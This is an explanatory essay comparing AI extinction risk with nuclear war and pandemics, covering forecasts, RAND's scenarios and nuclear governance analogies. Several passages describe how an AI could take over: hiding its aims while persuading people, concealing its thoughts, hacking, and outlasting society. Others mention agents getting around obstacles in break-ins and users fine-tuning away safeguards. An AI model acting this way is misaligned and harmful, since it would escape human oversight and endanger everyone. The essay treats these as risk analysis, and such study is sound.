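The American writer Jonathan Schell treated extinction as a subject of its own in *The fate of the Earth* (1982). He distinguished the deaths of everyone alive from the loss of all future generations, which he called a "second death". To show the difference, he imagined a substance that sterilised everyone but did no other harm. Scheffler used a similar case three decades later. Parfit published his comparison of two nuclear wars two years after Schell's book.

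Schell also argued that the stake in extinction is infinite and that a fraction of infinity is still infinite, so people have no right to gamble and should treat a possible extinction as if it were certain. But if the stake is infinite, a one-in-two chance of extinction is no worse than a one-in-a-billion chance, so there is no reason to spend anything on reducing the risk from the first to the second. The argument also gives no basis for choosing between two policies that each carry some risk. Bostrom's large but finite numbers avoid these problems.

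In his 2002 paper, Bostrom named the first atomic test as the first man-made existential risk. Before the middle of the twentieth century, he thought, only a comet or asteroid had posed a significant one. He counts subjective probabilities, so whether the test qualifies depends on whose estimate we use. Bethe told Horgan he had been completely certain before the test that the atmosphere would not ignite, so on his estimate there was no existential risk, though on Compton's there may have been. The arsenals that the United States and the Soviet Union built afterwards are a much firmer example, and Bostrom considered them a much greater risk. But he also measured newer dangers against nuclear war, calling it and asteroid strikes "mere preludes" to those of the twenty-first century, including superintelligence.

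### Thinking machines and the bomb

The first people to warn about intelligent machines lived through the same events, but not all of them compared the danger to the atomic bomb. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), Turing repeated his warning about machines taking control, but referred to Butler's fiction instead.

Norbert Wiener made an early comparison between computers and atomic weapons, but the harm he had in mind was unemployment. Time's *In Man's Image* quotes his book *Cybernetics* (1948), in which he says that long before Nagasaki he had seen in computing "another social potentiality of unheard-of importance for good and for evil". He thought machines would devalue the human brain as earlier machines had devalued the human arm, leaving many people with nothing to sell.

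By 1960, Norbert Wiener was worried about war. His paper *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) describes a machine that learns to win war games whose rules don't match what its country really wants. Wiener warns that such a machine might win on points while sacrificing every other interest, "even that of national survival" (quoted in *Norbert Wiener's paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*). This is a case of misalignment, and in 1960 the weapons could well have been nuclear.

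The statistician I. J. Good, who worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, was more hopeful. In 1965 he wrote that the first "ultraintelligent machine" would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He also thought human survival depended on building one soon.

### The 2023 statement

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, published a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from A.I ..." The best-known signatories included the leaders of OpenAI (Sam Altman), Google's AI laboratory (Demis Hassabis) and Anthropic (Dario Amodei), as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind modern AI (Eisikovits, 2023, *The 'existential danger' from AI isn't like an atomic bomb*).

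Elon Musk went further, calling AI a "significantly higher risk" than nuclear weapons (Klyman and Piliero, 2024, *AI and the A-bomb*). António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, proposed an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites around the world to check that governments aren't diverting material to weapons. Altman suggested one modelled on the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees the companies that run nuclear power plants. Neither agency has any power over the bombs that nuclear states already own, so even the people who invoked nuclear war were borrowing mainly from the regulation of nuclear energy.

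The nuclear precedent also appears in the 2026 argument over slowing frontier AI. The international ban on superintelligence that MIRI favours would be much like an arms-control treaty, and a position paper from the same year urges AI researchers to help lead arms control for military AI, as physicists did for nuclear weapons through Pugwash. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to restricting access can also be put in nuclear terms. Governments can guard enriched uranium, but not a model that anyone can download. Some of the older institutions concerned with nuclear weapons have also taken up AI. Klyman and Piliero wrote for the *Bulletin*, and the Federation of American Scientists, which began as an association of atomic scientists, published Kellett's argument that AI amplifies older dangers.

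### What the comparison is for

People use the nuclear comparison for several purposes, and an argument that serves one of them may do nothing for the others.

| Purpose | Example from the nuclear age | Does the 2023 sentence claim it? |
|---|---|---|
| Convey how large the harm could be | The manifesto ranks the loss of great cities below "universal death" | Yes. It names extinction and puts AI among "societal-scale risks" |
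| Justify acting on an uncertain danger | Physicists checked whether air could burn before they tested a bomb | Partly. It calls for priority but gives no argument |
| Lend scientists' authority | Nine Nobel laureates signed the manifesto | Not in its wording, only through its signatures |
| Suggest policies | Scientists from both blocs met at Pugwash | No |

The sentence is therefore a claim about priorities. It gives no probability of extinction, no date and no account of how AI would kill anyone. The word "alongside" doesn't imply that AI resembles a bomb or that its risk is as high as that of nuclear war, since it is compatible with a much higher or lower risk. The sentence describes pandemics and nuclear war as risks to society as a whole, not necessarily as risks of extinction. Such a short text was easy for people with different views to sign, so the list of names is poor evidence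 that they agreed on anything more specific.

Eisikovits objects that COVID-19 killed almost 7 million people and the bombs dropped on Japan probably killed more than 200,000, while AI was "nowhere near" able to do such damage. This is a fair point against anyone who thinks the AI of 2023 was as dangerous as a nuclear arsenal. It is weaker against the statement, which concerns a risk rather than past deaths. The atomic bomb had killed nobody when Bethe did his calculation. Part of the objection is also out of date. Eisikovits wrote that AI was far from planning its own intermediate goals, but in the 2026 break-ins, agents repeatedly found their own ways around obstacles.

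The comparison is most delicate when used to appeal to expert authority. The signatories of 1955 could say that the experts who knew most were the gloomiest, but today's AI experts disagree sharply. Several of the 2023 signatories also ran companies that were building the technology, which gave them both inside knowledge and a commercial interest. Torres thinks Russell and Einstein were right to worry about fallout given the science of their day, but that the fear of total extinction proved exaggerated. Torres guesses that warnings about AI will prove exaggerated as well, but admits that past false alarms don't guarantee that the next one will be false.

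The details of the comparison matter more when people use it to suggest policies. During the Cold War, for example, the United States shared with the Soviet Union a type of lock that prevents unauthorised people from using a nuclear weapon. Klyman and Piliero quote Jason Matheny, a former White House official, who wants an equivalent safety technology for AI that a country would be glad for its rivals to have. That proposal could be a good one even if AI could never cause extinction, and an AI risk as serious as nuclear war could still need entirely different rules.

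### Research on AI metaphors

People compare AI to many things besides nuclear weapons. Klyman and Piliero mention a list of 55 analogies drawn up by researchers at Cambridge. This is almost certainly the survey by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, who sorts metaphors by whether they describe what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for or what effects it has. The nuclear comparison belongs mainly in the last group, because it describes only how bad the results might be, whereas calling AI a tool, a brain or an alien mind describes the technology itself. Maas argues that metaphors influence policy at several stages, affecting, among other things, which problems reach lawmakers and which solutions then seem natural. For example, a lawmaker who thinks of AI as a weapon may look for ways to stop it spreading, while one who thinks of it as a medicine may ask for trials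 before anyone sells it.

It is harder to show that a metaphor changes anybody's mind. In a well-known 2011 experiment, the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky found that people were more likely to favour tougher enforcement when they read about crime as a "beast" than as a "virus". Gerard Steen and colleagues looked for the same effect in 2014 and did not find it.

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments on AI compared whole sets of headlines, so they can't show what the words "nuclear war" add to a warning about extinction. Researchers could test this directly and cheaply by showing one group the full 2023 sentence and another only the part before "alongside", then asking both to divide a fixed budget between AI safety, pandemics, nuclear weapons and present harms such as discrimination. The fixed budget matters because the comparison might raise concern about AI while drawing money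 away from the other dangers it mentions.

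## How deadly and how likely: nuclear war, pandemics and AI

To kill everyone, a disaster has to reach even people on remote islands, in submarines and at Antarctic research stations. Nuclear weapons and known diseases could kill enormous numbers of people, but probably not everyone.

### How a nuclear war could starve the world

Blast, heat and radiation would kill hundreds of millions of people in a war between the United States and Russia. Many more might die afterwards in a nuclear winter, when soot from burning cities cools the planet and crops fail. Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three other scientists made the idea famous in 1983. It works in four steps:

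1. Nuclear explosions set cities on fire. Where there is enough to burn, separate fires merge into a firestorm, which sucks in air from all sides and sends up a column of hot smoke. This happened at Hiroshima.
2. The smoke carries soot high into the atmosphere. Sunlight warms the black soot and the air around it, so it rises further, into the stratosphere. No rain falls there to wash it out, and it can stay for years.
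3. The soot spreads around the world and blocks sunlight. The surface cools, less water evaporates, and less rain falls.
4. Frost and short growing seasons ruin harvests, even in countries that no bomb has touched. Governments stop exporting food, and people in countries that rely on imports starve.

In 2007 Alan Robock and colleagues modelled a war that put 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. In their simulation, the world cooled by 7 to 8°C for several years and was still 4°C colder after a decade. For comparison, the world was about 5°C colder at the depth of the last ice age. In a 2022 paper in *Nature Food*, Lili Xia and colleagues added models of crops, fisheries and livestock to estimate how many people would go without food if international trade stopped.

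| War | Weapons | Soot (million tonnes) | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, smallest case | 100 | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, largest case | 500 | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States and Russia | 4,400 | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The model used the 2010 world population of about 6.7 billion, so roughly a billion people would survive even the largest war. Australia and New Zealand would do best.

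### The dispute over the soot

These figures depend heavily on how much soot rises above the rain. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at the Los Alamos laboratory simulated the fires from the smallest of these wars, which produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot. Most of it never rose above 12 kilometres, so it soon washed out and had much less effect on the climate. When they placed 5 million tonnes at high altitude, they got about the same cooling as Robock. The two groups therefore disagree mainly about the fires rather than the climate. Robock and colleagues replied that the district in the simulation had too little fuel for a firestorm.

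Real fires provide evidence for both sides. In 1991 Sagan warned that smoke from Kuwait's burning oil wells might disrupt farming across South Asia, but the smoke stayed fairly low and its effects were regional. In 2017 smoke from forest fires in Canada entered the stratosphere and climbed from about 12 to 23 kilometres within two months as the sun warmed it. This confirms that sunlight can make soot rise, but not that burning cities would send up enough soot to ruin harvests.

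The dispute greatly affects the estimated death toll, which could range from that of a regional disaster to billions. It has much less bearing on the risk of extinction, because about a billion people survive even in the most pessimistic of these models.

### Surviving without recovering

A nuclear war could also be an existential catastrophe if the survivors never rebuilt an advanced civilisation. Population loss alone would not stop them from rebuilding. At 1% growth a year, a billion people would become eight billion in about 210 years, and 5,000 people would reach eight billion in about 1,400 years.

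Rebuilding industry might be harder. Miners have already taken much of the coal, oil and ore that was easiest to reach, and a lot of technical knowledge would die with the people who had it. But survivors would have domesticated crops, libraries and refined metal from the ruins. No past collapse was similar enough to show which of these would matter most.

Greaves's test compares the expected loss of value from an event with the loss from painless extinction, so whether a nuclear war counts as an existential catastrophe depends on the chance of recovery. Suppose humanity's future is worth 100 and a world that never recovers is worth nearly nothing. If survivors have a 90% chance of rebuilding, the war removes about 10% of the expected value, which is too little to count at either of her suggested thresholds. If they have a 40% chance, it removes about 60% and counts at the lower threshold.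 Someone can therefore think nuclear war is fairly likely this century and still consider an existential catastrophe from it very unlikely.

### Why pandemics usually leave survivors

The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's population between 1347 and 1351. The 1918 influenza killed perhaps 50 million people, about 3% of humanity. After 1492, diseases from overseas, together with war and forced labour, may have reduced the native population of the Americas by 90% in just over a century. Natural diseases tend to leave survivors because some people resist infection, others live far away or isolate themselves, and a disease spreads more slowly as it runs out of people to infect.

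Animals provide more extreme cases. In 1950 Australian scientists released a virus to control rabbits, and the first strain killed more than 99% of those it infected. The rabbits survived as a species, partly because milder strains took over. But a fungal disease has probably wiped out around 90 amphibian species, so diseases can cause extinction. Many of those species lived in small areas, whereas humans live almost everywhere.

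A designed disease might not have the same limits, and AI could make one easier to design. Researchers at RAND, an American institute best known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, examined this possibility.

### RAND's three scenarios

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the RAND scientist Michael Vermeer, working with an engineer and a mathematician, set out to test the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity". They thought humans were too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They did not ask whether an AI would try to kill everyone, only whether it could succeed, as Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

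They considered three routes:

- **Nuclear weapons.** An AI that could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads would probably still leave survivors. There are too few warheads to irradiate all farmland, and burning the most flammable places would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs.
- **Disease.** Vermeer's team thought that a combination of designed pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it infected, and that AI could help to spread it quickly. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach them too.
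- **Climate.** Ordinary global warming would leave people somewhere to live, if only near the poles. But some industrial gases warm the planet far more than carbon dioxide does, and enough of them could make it uninhabitable. An AI would have to organise their production on a huge scale without international monitors stopping it.

Vermeer uses arithmetic to show how hard extinction by disease would be. About 8.2 billion people are alive, so a disease that killed 99.99% of them would leave 820,000 survivors. He thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 5,000, the disease would have to kill more than 99.99994% of humanity.

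This is a percentage of everyone alive, not just those infected. If 1% of people avoided infection, 82 million would survive even a disease that killed everyone who caught it. Isolation would therefore protect humanity much better than a slightly lower death rate among the infected.

Vermeer's team did not think any of these scenarios could cause extinction by accident. To cause extinction, an AI would need a goal that involved extinction, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and the ability to keep operating after society collapsed. The team thought people might create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

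The study is strongest on nuclear weapons, where the number of warheads sets a real limit. It doesn't establish the original hypothesis, because it didn't rule out two of the three routes. Vermeer writes of AI killing everyone, "It is not absurd to say it could." He also opposes halting AI development, because people care a great deal about its benefits. Weighing those benefits against an uncertain danger is a judgment that the calculations about warheads and pathogens can't settle.

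### An AI with unlimited time

Critics of the study object that an AI would not need to kill everyone to take control. They cite the Netherlands, which surrendered in May 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.013% of the population. The example makes conquest look too easy, because the Dutch army had already been losing for several days. But conquerors usually win by making resistance hopeless, long before killing most of the population.

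If people permanently lost control, an AI that aimed to exterminate them would not have to do it quickly. It could search for isolated communities over centuries, prevent survivors from rebuilding, or keep people working until machines could replace them. The AI would still have to meet Vermeer's fourth requirement, the ability to operate without people, but not at the start.

Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, has a different list of four requirements. He thinks a superintelligent AI could kill everyone if it was skilled at hacking, persuasion, concealing its thoughts and coordinating many agents, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). These skills overlap with control, persuasion and secrecy on RAND's list. But Irving leaves out the ability to operate without people, an omission that makes more sense if an AI can take control first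 and build what it needs later.

The critics also point out that RAND examined only three routes to extinction, and a superintelligence might find others. This is a fair objection to any claim that extinction is impossible, but it is weaker as evidence that extinction is likely, because nobody can check how difficult an unspecified plan would be. An AI with unlimited time would have the opportunity to kill everyone, but it would still need a reason to do so.

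### Estimates from 2020 to 2023

In 2020, Ord published one of the best-known comparisons of these dangers, estimating the chance that each would cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. He warned that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. Even if his figure for AI was three times too high and his figure for nuclear war three times too low, AI would still be about eleven times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe. His estimates assume that people will respond to the risks, and he thought the total risk would be about twice as high if they did not.

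In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies predictions, brought together a larger group for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The group included 80 specialists and 89 superforecasters, who have unusually accurate records on short-range questions. They debated and tried to change each other's minds. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people remaining alive.

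| Estimate | Event and time span | AI | Nuclear war | Engineered pandemics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord (2020) | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | 10% | 0.1% | 3.3% |
| Superforecasters' median (2022) | Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 4% | 0.8% |
| Specialists' median (2022) | Catastrophe by 2100 | 12% | 8% | 3% |
| Superforecasters' median (2022) | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.074% | 0.01% |
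| Specialists' median (2022) | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.55% | 1% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear war was about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction. Dividing each extinction figure by the matching catastrophe figure gives a rough idea of how often they expected a catastrophe to kill everyone: about 18% of the time for AI but only 2% for nuclear war. The greatest disagreement was over engineered pandemics. By the same method, specialists expected about a third of these catastrophes to end in extinction, compared with about 1% for superforecasters. (These ratios are approximate because each median comes from a separate question.)

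Medians also hide very large differences between individuals. Answers on extinction from AI ranged from zero to about 75%, according to Shendruk's *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute later asked 22 people who disagreed about AI to look for the reasons they disagreed. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%, according to the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. Months of discussion did little to bring their estimates closer.

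In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, about 15% of those they contacted. One group estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and the median answer was 5%. Another group gave a median of 10% for the chance that people's inability to control AI would cause the same outcome, even though this is only one way AI advances could cause it. Different people answered the two questions, but the result suggests that mentioning a specific cause made the danger seem more likely.

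All of these estimates are out of date, because AI has changed so much since people made them. Some of the tournament's short-range forecasts were also poor. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it an 8.6% chance. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Both groups underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters did so by more. But the institute found no clear relationship between participants' accuracy on short-range questions and their estimates of existential risk, so the short-range results don't show who was right about extinction.

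### Forecasts and warnings in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a regular panel of experts. In May and June 2026, the panel gave a 2% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least 10% of humanity by 2050, and a 5% chance by 2100. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that both experts and superforecasters thought AI would more likely than not cause a major harm by 2050, though one much smaller than a global catastrophe.

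The Forecasting Research Institute has also started asking AI models for forecasts. In July 2026, a model matched superforecasters on the institute's test of forecasting ability. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a dashboard that takes the median forecast from four leading models. In September, the median probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 was 6%, three times the experts' figure. Individual models' forecasts ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

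| Source | Catastrophe from AI by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Catastrophe from any cause by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, May–June 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% | 4.2% |
| Four AI models, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% | 8.5% |

The two sets of forecasts differ mainly over AI. Subtracting the AI figure from the total leaves a little over 2% in both sets for all other causes, including nuclear war and pandemics. The models may draw on more knowledge than the experts, but their training data also included a large amount of human writing about AI disasters. A good record on questions that can be checked soon is only limited evidence of skill at predicting events in 2050.

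People who specialise in these dangers are much more worried. In February 2026, 59 attendees at a meeting of leaders and researchers in the field gave a median estimate of a 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The group was self-selected, since people who think the danger is small are less likely to attend such a meeting. The question also covered disempowerment, which need not kill anyone.

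Extinction estimates became front-page news that September, after Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, supported him and put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). If Hubinger is right, the experts' 2% estimate for a smaller catastrophe by 2050 is at least five times too low.

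Irving went further in October, putting the chance that superintelligent AI will kill everyone at about 50%, though he claimed no precision. In November Nikola Jurkovic, a researcher at METR, published a letter to his family. *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Faces a 'Coin Toss' on Survival by 2030* (Faisal, 2026) quotes his estimate that, without a substantial deliberate slowdown, the chance that humanity is "destroyed or disempowered before the end of 2030" is similar to a coin toss. Jurkovic also gave a 5% to 20% chance that AI will have taken over or everyone will be dead by the end of 2027.

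Others preferred not to give a number. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who had long expected AI to develop gradually and safely, now sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, thinks doom from AI is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust, while Geoffrey Hinton has estimated a 10% to 20% chance of extinction but told CNN that anyone who gives such numbers is "just making a wild guess". The article notes that "doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control.

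Retellings often lose these distinctions. Dario Amodei said there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which the Forecasting Research Institute changed to a 25% chance of extinction. Shendruk quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly but describes it as a forecast for 2030. Deccan Chronicle's headline, *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026), omits Jurkovic's condition that nobody slows development down.

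Estimates over different periods are also hard to compare because the risk may change over time. If a 10% risk over the next decade continued at the same rate until 2100, the total would be about 54%. But if the danger came only from the transition to superintelligence and ended soon afterwards, the total might stay near 10%.

### Numbers without past cases

In 1662 John Graunt used London parish records to calculate that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before age six. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* points out that anyone with the same records could check his sums. Nobody has comparable records for "P(doom)", the popular shorthand for the probability of a disaster caused by AI.

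The political scientist Seva Gunitsky objected in September 2026 that such numbers turn uncertainty into false precision. Shendruk similarly calls P(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and argues that people trust an estimate because of who gives it, not how that person arrived at it. She adds that combining many baseless numbers produces only another baseless number. That claim is too strong if the people giving estimates have different information, because averaging can cancel out their separate mistakes. But averaging can't correct a mistake they all share, such as a false belief about how superintelligence would behave.

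Narayanan and Kapoor made a more detailed case in 2024 on their site AI Snake Oil. They argued that people can estimate a probability by counting similar past events, by calculating from a well-tested theory, or by using judgment. Astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid impact from craters and the laws of motion. For extinction by AI, there are no similar events to count and no reliable theory, which leaves only judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think that is a good enough basis for policies that restrict what people may do.

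Scoring forecasts can show whose judgment is good, but it works badly for rare events. If a forecaster gives each of many events a 1% chance, rejecting that forecast with 95% confidence would take about 300 events, none of which happened. METR's 44 incidents were likewise too few to rule out a small chance of catastrophe. The economist Tim Harford (2026) observes in *The problem with P(doom)* that the usual test of a prediction, setting a deadline and waiting, is "not wholly satisfactory" when the prediction is that everyone will die.

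If everyone survives, waiting also teaches us less about the risk than one might expect. Suppose people are still in charge in 2031 and nobody has slowed AI down. Jurkovic gave this about a 50% chance, while someone who considered the danger negligible would give it almost 100%. The outcome would favour the optimist's view by only two to one, which is as strong as the evidence that a coin is two-headed after one flip lands heads.

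*Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that many possible harms from frontier AI have "neither occurred nor been meaningfully imagined", so forecasters don't have a complete list of events to assign probabilities to. This could make their estimates too low, though vivid stories can also make them too high. Recht (2026), in *The Doom Franchise*, compares AI forecasts to 1970s computer models that predicted environmental collapse from population growth, and argues that charts and simulations give such warnings an "illusory objectivity".

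The way researchers ask about extinction risk can affect people's answers even more than the evidence does. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 as a percentage, the typical answer was a few percent. When it gave others a scale with examples of very unlikely events, the typical answer was about one in 30 million. This gap suggests that respondents don't have a definite probability in mind.

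### The Bayesian reply

Like Bostrom, Bayesians treat a probability as a degree of belief, which people should revise as they get new evidence. On this view, someone who gives a 10% estimate is about as confident in the disaster as in drawing a particular ball from a bag of ten, and isn't claiming that AI would destroy one in ten similar worlds.

One way to choose a starting estimate is to use a reference class, a group of past events that resemble the new one. Under a simple rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, if none of *n* similar events caused a disaster, the chance that the next one will is 1/(*n* + 2). If AI is grouped with ten earlier technologies that transformed society, the rule gives it about an 8% chance of causing extinction. If it is grouped with a thousand ordinary inventions, the chance is about 0.1%. The rule doesn't determine which group AI belongs to.

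Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, compared AI with corporations, human intelligence and other cases. The starting estimate for extinction by 2070 depended heavily on the comparison, ranging from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. He concluded that the comparisons gave a reason for concern but mostly did not support a probability above one half.

New evidence narrows the gap between estimates only if it is strong enough. Suppose an experiment produces a result that is ten times as likely if AI will kill everyone as if it won't. Someone who started at 1 in 6 (odds of 1 to 5) moves to 67% (odds of 2 to 1). Someone who started at 1 in 10,000 moves to about 0.1%. Both have updated correctly, but they still disagree about whether extinction is likely.

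*Unprecedented catastrophes have non-canonical probabilities* accepts Bayesian reasoning but argues that a probability of doom differs in structure from the probability that a bridge will collapse. Engineers who disagree about a bridge can measure its materials and test similar structures until their estimates agree, but people who disagree about superintelligence may have no comparable tests.

In *Science and speculation*, Cotra (2026) defends strict scientific standards because they help people with different starting beliefs agree, but notes that this agreement can come very late. Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming effect of carbon dioxide in 1896, about eighty years before scientists reached anything like a consensus.

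Gary Marcus argues that critics confuse what people can know with what can happen, since a threat can kill us even if we can't estimate its probability. Governments also have to choose a policy, and doing nothing is one of the choices. A government that rejects every precaution is acting as if the risk is too small to justify any of them, even if it never states a probability.

An exact number matters only when it would change the decision. Suppose a precaution would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth, but its downsides are as bad as losing one in every 10,000 lives. It is worth taking if the risk is above 0.1%. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% and the specialists' 3% are both above that, so the two groups could agree on the precaution despite disagreeing about the risk. If the downsides were fifty times worse, the risk would have to exceed 5%, and the decision would depend on whether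 these groups or people like Hubinger are right.

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) calculates that reducing the probability of extinction by 0.1% would save more than eight million lives in expectation. The reduction here is 0.1 percentage points (0.001 × 8.2 billion people = 8.2 million). Reducing a 10% risk by 0.1% of its value, to 9.99%, would save only about 820,000. Neither calculation includes future generations, and both assume that someone can estimate how much a particular action reduces the risk, which may be harder than estimating the risk itself.

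Harford thinks exchanging P(doom) estimates may be a poor way to start discussing what to do. He describes a computer company that carefully forecast the total demand for computing power but didn't consider that people might want laptops and game consoles instead of mainframes. Similarly, two people who both put P(doom) at 10% may need different precautions if one fears an engineered pandemic and the other an AI takeover.

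Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, asks forecasters to state their assumptions and say what would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute does a little of this on its dashboard. It asked the AI models how their forecasts would change if AI capabilities improved faster than expected over the next six months. Their estimated probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, from 0.47% to about 0.67%. People can check within months whether capabilities have improved that quickly, but they still can't check whether raising the estimate to 0.67% was right.

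## Where the comparisons with nuclear weapons and pandemics hold and fail

People use the nuclear comparison to support two claims. The first is that advanced AI could do as much harm as a nuclear war, or more. The second is that governments could manage AI with the tools they developed for nuclear weapons, such as inspections, treaties and deterrence. Software is easy to copy, which can support the first claim and undermine the second. A dangerous AI system could do harm in many places at once, and inspectors could never be sure they had found every copy.

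Klyman and Piliero list ten features that AI and nuclear weapons share and ten that only AI has, and conclude that the differences matter more. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, an article for the British institute Chatham House, Afina and Lewis (2023) call AI "the very opposite of nuclear weapons" because so many people use it for so many things. The table compares eight features.

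| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI | Claim about scale | Claim about control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce inputs | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Advanced chips and a lot of electricity | Limits who can build the most dangerous systems | Supports it while chips stay scarce |
| Rivalry between states | Mainly the United States and the Soviet Union at first | Mainly the United States and China | Leaders may accept larger risks | Weakens it unless rivals fear the same outcome |
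| Dual use | A blurred line between fuel and bomb material | No line, since one model can do both | Harmful abilities spread along with useful ones | Weakens it |
| Everyday benefits | None from the weapons themselves | Medicine, research, software | Wide dependence would make a failure worse | Weakens it, because limits cost more |
| Ease of copying | Somebody has to build each bomb | Anyone with the files can copy them | One dangerous system could become thousands | Weakens it once a model is released or stolen |
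| Developers | Governments | Mostly companies | Little effect | Mixed |
| Understanding of the mechanism | Well-tested physics | No comparable theory | Nobody can calculate the worst case | Weakens it, because inspectors don't know what to measure |
| Acting by itself | No | Increasingly | Harm needs no human decision | Weakens it, because safeguards must also restrain the system |

### Uranium, chips and copies

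Very few countries can produce bomb-grade uranium or plutonium. The chips needed for advanced AI are also concentrated in a few countries. Klyman and Piliero estimate that the United States and China together have more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing power. This is the most useful similarity for anyone who wants to control AI, because governments can track and restrict physical goods.

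Bomb materials and AI chips leave different evidence, however. Afina and Lewis explain that bomb materials have unique signatures, so inspectors can detect secret work from tiny traces. A chip that trains a dangerous model looks the same as one that answers customers' questions. Inspectors could find a large data centre from its buildings and power supply, but they would need its records to learn what it was doing.

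Chips may also become a weaker bottleneck over time, because better methods can reduce the computation needed for a given result, whereas the amount of uranium needed for a bomb doesn't shrink like that. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, the size at which California's SB 53 starts to apply, takes about 32,000 chips three months if each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. That many chips are hard to hide, but if better methods halve the computation needed for the same result every year, 1,000 chips will be enough five years later.

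Once a model exists, controlling chips helps much less. Klyman and Piliero point out that reactors, centrifuges and scientists are easy to notice crossing a border, but that very little can stop an openly released model from spreading. Users can also cheaply remove its safeguards by fine-tuning it (training it a little further on new data).

### Benefits and builders

The line between peaceful and military nuclear technology is blurrier than Klyman and Piliero suggest. They see a hard line because a power station needs neither bomb-grade uranium nor plutonium separated from spent fuel. But France separates plutonium from spent fuel commercially, and the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb. India's 1974 test explosion used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. AI lacks even a blurred line, since a model that helps chemists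 design medicines might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

A country can give up nuclear weapons and keep its nuclear power stations, but if it gave up the most capable AI, it would lose much of what people want AI for. These benefits give many people with no interest in weapons a good reason to oppose limits on AI, though they don't make AI any safer.

Governments built the first nuclear weapons, whereas in 2023 companies built 51 notable AI models and governments built two. A government therefore can't stop AI development just by giving orders to its own laboratories. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, also sees an advantage in this, because companies' standards and testing methods are already partly public and an international agreement can refer to them more easily than to a secret weapons programme.

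### A bomb does not try to leave its bunker

Physicists can calculate what a bomb of a given size would destroy, and RAND's researchers could use the number of warheads to put an upper limit on how many people a nuclear war might kill. Nobody can make comparable estimates for a superintelligence, so the nuclear comparison can't be used to determine whether the worst case for AI is smaller or larger than a nuclear war.

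The same ignorance makes agreements harder to design. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) points out that governments can count each other's warheads but can only estimate the capacity of a rival's data centres. Experts disagree about whether tests measure a model's abilities accurately, and nobody knows how those abilities would carry over to a battlefield.

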